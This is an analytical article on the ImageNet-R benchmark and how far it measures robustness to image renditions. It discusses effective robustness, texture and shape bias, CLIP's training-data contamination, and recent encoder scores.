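- *Diverse Data Augmentation* has support on ImageNet-C, Real Blurry Images and ImageNet-R, but not on StoreFronts, DeepFashion or ImageNet-A.
- *Pretraining* has the same pattern as self-attention, if one leaves out networks trained on web images.

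Hendrycks and colleagues judge *Texture Bias* the best supported of their seven hypotheses, because augmentations that distort texture recover accuracy on renditions. They add that the results on French shop fronts show "there is more to robustness than texture bias alone".

The verdicts on methods are less firm than they look. In the summary table of the 2020 version, a minus sign means either "an absence of evidence or evidence against", two very different findings. Self-attention gets a minus on ImageNet-R, where it harms larger networks. Larger models get a minus on DeepFashion, where ResNet-152 raises the shifted score by 2.0 points and the ordinary score by 2.4. This is their only minus, but nobody tested them on StoreFronts. The tables also have no error bars, although one DeepFashion test set has only 480 pictures. Readers can't tell whether a difference of a few tenths of a point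 would still appear if the network were trained again.

The results fit the 2020 version's *Multivariate* hypothesis, that no single number determines robustness. Pretraining is the best method on DeepFashion and close to the worst on ImageNet-R. But the hypothesis is weak, since any two shifts that rank the methods differently would support it. It doesn't predict how many kinds of robustness there are or which shifts involve the same kind.

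### Why a smaller gap can mislead

Adversarial training has the smallest gap in the table, at 43.5 points, but the highest error on ImageNet-R. It narrows the gap because it raises the error on ordinary photographs by 17.2 points and the error on renditions by only 4.7. A network that guessed at random would have a gap of about zero. CBAM lowers both errors on ResNet-50 but widens the gap by 0.2 points, because it lowers the error on ordinary photographs slightly more.

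Effective robustness, ρ, deals with this by comparing a network's accuracy on shifted data with β, the accuracy expected of a standard model. Taori and colleagues fit the line for β in log-odds, a scale on which going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%:

$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the line. A ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix classifies 46.8% of ImageNet-R correctly, and Taori and colleagues give its ρ as 10.2 points. So the line predicts about 36.6% for a standard network with the same ordinary accuracy, which is plausible because the plain ResNet-50 scores 36.1%.

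A network can also have a high ρ because its ordinary accuracy is poor. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, τ, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted data compared with the same network before the intervention. A useful method should have a positive ρ and a positive τ. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a τ of −4.7 on ImageNet-R, so it fails this test. But another adversarially trained network, with added layers that remove noise from its internal features, has a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7.

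Larger models also look less robust by this measure than by the gap. ResNet-152 has a smaller gap than ResNet-50, but standard networks of different sizes define the line, and Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture rarely moves a model far from it. Larger models probably do better on ImageNet-R because their ordinary accuracy is higher.

### The reply from Taori and colleagues

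Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their comparison of 204 models and confirmed the main result. DeepAugment with AugMix has an effective robustness (ρ) of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R with a ResNet-50 and 11.2 with a ResNeXt-101, higher than most other models. On ImageNet-C, the same ResNet-50 reaches 14.2, compared with 13.3 for a ResNet-50 trained on four of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

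But they found that DeepAugment, despite its gain on renditions, gave no effective robustness on new photographs, either in ImageNetV2 or in ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to renditions is only 0.35 across all non-standard models, but 0.76 among those that use a robustness method other than adversarial training or extra data. This second group includes the augmentation methods, so an engineer choosing between augmentations can learn something about renditions from ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C is much less informative for comparing an augmented network with an adversarially trained one.

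The dispute is therefore narrower than the hypotheses suggested. Basart and colleagues were right that a synthetic method can help a lot on natural images, but it often doesn't, as Taori and colleagues argued and the results on French shop fronts and clothing support. Taori and colleagues were also right to insist on controlling for ordinary accuracy, because the adversarial result is easy to misread without that control.

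### Later tests of the texture explanation

Basart and colleagues inferred that texture bias harms robustness from which augmentations worked, and did not measure how much each network relied on shape.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, made that measurement for 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, all without outside data. They measured each network's shape bias on Geirhos and colleagues' pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and compared it with accuracy on four groups of tests: ordinary photographs, corrupted or difficult pictures, pictures such as sketches and renditions, and adversarial attacks.

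Shape bias did not consistently predict accuracy. Networks with more of it did worse on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, more shape bias went with higher accuracy only on the group of datasets that includes ImageNet-R, and the correlation was moderate. That correlation is hard to interpret because the group's score also includes a stylized version of ImageNet, which favours networks trained on stylized pictures. Among adversarially trained networks, those that relied about equally on shape and texture did best on this group.

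Gavrikov and Keuper also filtered photographs to leave only fine detail, producing images that people are unlikely to recognise. They show examples that the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix classifies correctly and most other networks do not. Part of its gain may therefore come from using fine detail better, rather than from ignoring it. The effect is small, since even the best network recognises only about 9% of these images.

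The claim that networks lean towards texture is also disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflicting pictures gave texture an advantage because it filled the background as well as the object. The texture also carried colours and bits of outline from its own class. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

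Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time in 800 photographs from 16 broad categories and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt the overall outline and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. Twenty people took the same test.

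| Feature weakened | ResNet-50, accuracy kept (%) | People, accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 80 | 98 |
| Overall shape | 83 | 97 |
| Local shape | 28 | 76 |
| Colour | 92 | 100 |

Researchers have concluded that ordinary ResNet-50s depend mainly on local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe keeps 62% of its accuracy when local shape is disrupted, so this dependence comes at least partly from training rather than architecture.

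The comparison between texture and local shape is uneven, though. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left about half of the texture in a picture, while fine shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces. The network still loses far more performance than people do when texture is weakened, so it could depend on texture more than people do, even if texture isn't what it depends on most.

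ImageNet-R renditions change small contours as well as texture, so the local-shape explanation is a serious alternative to the texture explanation. The gains from augmentation don't show which is correct.

### Can one score measure robustness?

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) have since tested the multivariate proposal on a much larger scale in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. For each of 172 pairs of datasets, they fine-tuned networks on one dataset and tested them on the other.

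Ordinary accuracy alone does not determine robustness, since Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on the original and shifted datasets rose together for only some pairs of datasets. In other pairs, networks with nearly the same ordinary accuracy differed widely on the shifted data, all networks failed on it, or the two accuracies were unrelated. No method was best everywhere. But they found no pair in which higher ordinary accuracy systematically went with lower shifted accuracy, and ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy better than any other measure available from the original dataset.

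They also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain many measurements. It gave four factors: one for accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and adversarial pictures, one specific to shifted data, one for how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, and one for differences in its predictions between groups of pictures. The differences between dataset pairs are better evidence for the multivariate proposal than these factors are, because the last two factors are not about accuracy under shift, and Wenzel and colleagues averaged each network's results over the shifted datasets before the analysis, which removes much of the variation between shifts.

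Accuracy on simulated corruptions added little to ordinary accuracy as a predictor of performance on a new distribution shift. It was less informative for networks trained on real pictures and tested on artificial ones, such as sketches, than for the reverse. ImageNet-R mostly involves going from real to artificial pictures, so the correlation of 0.76 among augmentation methods may not hold for other datasets. Accuracy on other shifted datasets predicted performance on a new shift better than either ordinary accuracy or corruption scores did.

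## What ImageNet-R measures in models trained on web images

Pretraining on Instagram images produces the largest gain on ImageNet-R, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose not to credit it. The pretraining lowers a ResNeXt-101's error from 57.5% to 24.2% and narrows its gap from 51.3 points to 20.1. The supplementary material mistakenly gives the improvement as 37.5%, but the error falls by 33.3 percentage points, or 58% of its original value.

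They discounted this result because Instagram contains renditions, and they had no reason to think these had been filtered out. Without seeing the training images, they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was "an actual distribution shift" for the network. They gave more weight to pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which barely helped. But the Instagram collection is also about 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K, so this comparison can't separate the effect of renditions from the effect of size.

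The same doubt applies to most of the strong vision models that followed. ImageNet-R tests how a model handles an unfamiliar style only if the training data lacks that style. Large models now usually train on images collected from the web, which may include the styles in ImageNet-R.

### CLIP's score on renditions

OpenAI published CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. It has an image network and a text network, trained together so that a picture and its text produce similar outputs. To classify a picture, the user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a lighthouse", and CLIP picks the class whose description best matches the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples of the task.

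*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best CLIP model has a zero-shot accuracy of 88.9% on ImageNet-R. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison was 80.0%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, this CLIP model is about as accurate as a ResNet-101, which classifies 39.3% of ImageNet-R correctly. CLIP's effective robustness on renditions is therefore very high. Radford and colleagues thought the ImageNet-R result probably reflected "significant amounts of creative content" in the training data.

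The CLIP paper also describes a case in which the training data lacked the relevant kind of picture. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is 88%. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, reaches 92.5%. A search of CLIP's training data found almost no images that looked like MNIST digits.

### What makes CLIP robust

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways, any of which could explain its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five: the amount of training data, the kind of data, the captions used in training, the text descriptions used at test time, and the training objective.

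To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. A CLIP model trained on these captioned photographs was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs. The CLIP model's accuracy was 31.5% on ImageNet and 10.9% on ImageNet-R.

They then tried the reverse, keeping web images but removing most of the language. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without captions, then fine-tuned it on labels made by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. This network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

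When Fang and colleagues varied the descriptions used at test time, even padding them with random words, effective robustness rose only when ordinary accuracy fell substantially. The training objective made little difference either, and Taori and colleagues had already ruled out the amount of data. The descriptions were a plausible explanation for robustness on ImageNet-R because their wording can overlap with the search words that Hendrycks and colleagues used to collect it, which include tattoo, origami and graffiti. The list in *Perception Encoder* (2025), which presents a later model of the same type, includes "a tattoo of a", "the origami" and "graffiti of a", each followed by the class name.

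The remaining explanation is the kind of training data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports this explanation with its finding that CLIP models trained on any of several web collections are robust, while those trained on captioned ImageNet photographs are not. Neither result shows which property of web images matters. Web collections may contain more varied photographs, from which a model learns features that also work on drawings, or they may simply contain drawings.

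### Removing the most similar images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested a narrow version of the second explanation. They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, cut down to about 200 million by removing near-duplicates within it. For each ImageNet-R picture *t*, they deleted every LAION picture *x* for which

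$$s(t,x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

where *s* is the similarity of two pictures according to a CLIP image network, and *z* ranges over ImageNet's training photographs. After this step, no LAION picture was closer to a test picture than the closest ImageNet photograph was.

The rule deleted 5.7 million pictures, but accuracy on ImageNet-R fell only from 72.9% to 69.5%. The same procedure lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Close matches to the test images therefore account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

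However, the procedure leaves many renditions in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, it removes similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023 and did not claim to have tested CLIP on an unfamiliar style.

### Training on photographs only

Several of the same researchers ran that test a year later. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes duplicates of test images from domain contamination, which occurs when the training data contains images of the same kind as the test set, even without duplicates. To remove this contamination, the researchers had to find the renditions among 200 million images.

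One of them labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous. The main criterion was texture. Pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as photographs, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Two others relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93%.

The team then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images. They set the confidence thresholds so that 98% of the pictures accepted as photographs, and 98% of those accepted as renditions, were correct on a validation set. This strict standard rejected more than half of the real photographs, but it still left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. With these they trained small CLIP models from scratch on datasets of equal size:

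| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on photograph tests (%) | Accuracy on rendition tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.88 | 21.98 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.62 | 40.66 |

The rendition score is an average over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets of paintings, clip art and other graphics from the DomainNet collection, so it isn't comparable with CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R alone.

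Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls to little more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changes. Ambiguous images, such as collages, could also explain the drop, since the random sample contains many of them and the photograph-only set lacks them. The second row helps to rule this out, because adding only clear renditions restores the score.

This fits the 2023 result. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on the most heavily pruned dataset from the earlier study and found that at least 11 million renditions remained. A model can apparently recognise a drawing of a dog without having seen one, as long as it has seen photographs of dogs and drawings of other things. This is a real form of generalization, but it is easier than recognising a dog in a style the model has never seen, and it is mostly what ImageNet-R measures in web-trained models.

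Models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. So CLIP does transfer some knowledge from photographs to renditions, though much less than its usual scores suggest.

ImageNet-R remains a fair test for networks trained only on ImageNet, including those in the earlier comparisons of DeepAugment, AugMix and the other augmentation methods. The team estimates that about 1% of ImageNet's training images are renditions. ResNet-50s trained on a version of ImageNet filtered to keep only photographs did about as well on rendition tests as those trained on unfiltered samples of the same size.

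The main uncertainty about the experiment is scale. The team trained only one small CLIP architecture, on at most tens of millions of images. They expect the result to hold for larger datasets because the photograph-only models were about 0.4 times as accurate as the random-sample models on most rendition tests, whether they trained on 4 million images or 57 million. That is good evidence for moderately larger datasets, but weaker evidence for the billions of images that some vision models now learn from.

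They also studied only the shift from photographs to renditions and did not control which objects appeared in each training set. Differences in those objects are unlikely to explain the main result, since the models were almost equally accurate on photographs.

### What ImageNet-R contains

In the same work, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 ImageNet-R images by hand and counted 859 renditions, 119 ambiguous images and 22 photographs. Their labelling rules treat a tattoo on a clearly visible hand or back as ambiguous, along with a sculpture that has real objects around it. Hendrycks and colleagues searched for tattoos and sculptures on purpose, so the ambiguous images are not necessarily mistakes in ImageNet-R.

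The paper lists ImageNet-R among the test sets in which at least 5% of images come from the wrong domain. It bases this on the automatic classifiers, which at their ordinary settings label 9.75% of ImageNet-R images as photographs. The hand labels give 2.2% and are probably more reliable. If so, stray photographs can add at most about two points to a model's score, far too little to explain the difference between CLIP and a ResNet-50.

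The team also made a stricter version of ImageNet-R, keeping only the pictures that their classifiers confidently labeled as renditions. It has 15,847 images and still covers all 200 classes. Across the stricter versions of all seven rendition tests, the photograph-only model's average drops from 21.98% to 17.81%, while the random-sample model's drops only from 40.66% to 39.58%.

### Current scores and uses

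Developers still report ImageNet-R scores for new vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into features for other systems to use. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several by freezing each encoder and training a simple linear classifier on its features, using ImageNet's photographs:

| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
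| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 67.6 | 49.5 |

Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 learn from images and text, as CLIP does. The other three learn from images alone.

These scores are not directly comparable with CLIP's zero-shot 88.9%. When Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features in a similar way, accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, to 84.2%. Fitting a model to photographs can make it worse at renditions, so the newer encoders might also score higher on ImageNet-R without that training.

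ImageNet-R is close to saturated for the strongest encoders, and the top three score within about a point of one another. Google's ViT-22B, an older and much larger model trained on billions of labelled images, reached 94.3% under a slightly different procedure, as did Google's smaller ViT-e. The test still separates weaker encoders well. For example, DINOv2 and Franca differ by 2.5 points on ImageNet but by 13.5 on ImageNet-R.

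A higher ImageNet-R score doesn't show why an encoder improved. DINOv3 gains 10 points over DINOv2 on ImageNet-R and only about one on ImageNet. Its developers changed the training method and the data, and they drew much of the new data from public Instagram posts, the source that led Hendrycks and colleagues to discount their pretraining result. Without a version trained only on photographs, nobody can say how much of the gain comes from having seen renditions in training.

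Researchers also use ImageNet-R in continual learning, where a network learns new classes in stages without forgetting the old ones. They commonly train on 24,000 of its images and test on the other 6,000. Because the training data then includes renditions, these scores are weak evidence of robustness to an unfamiliar style. In test-time adaptation, where a model adapts using unlabelled test images, ImageNet-R still serves its original purpose of testing models under a distribution shift. If the starting model is CLIP, however, its training data already included many renditions.

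ImageNet-R also can't show how much stylization a model tolerates, because the degree of style in its pictures isn't measured. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of ImageNet classes with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and added small sets of extra weights that push the output towards a chosen change, such as a cartoon style or snow. They increased the change gradually by raising the strength of these weights. They tested more than 40 classifiers and found that the ranking depended on both the type of change and its strength. Controlling the strength makes the measurement finer, but it doesn't remove domain contamination, since a web-trained classifier was probably trained on many cartoons.
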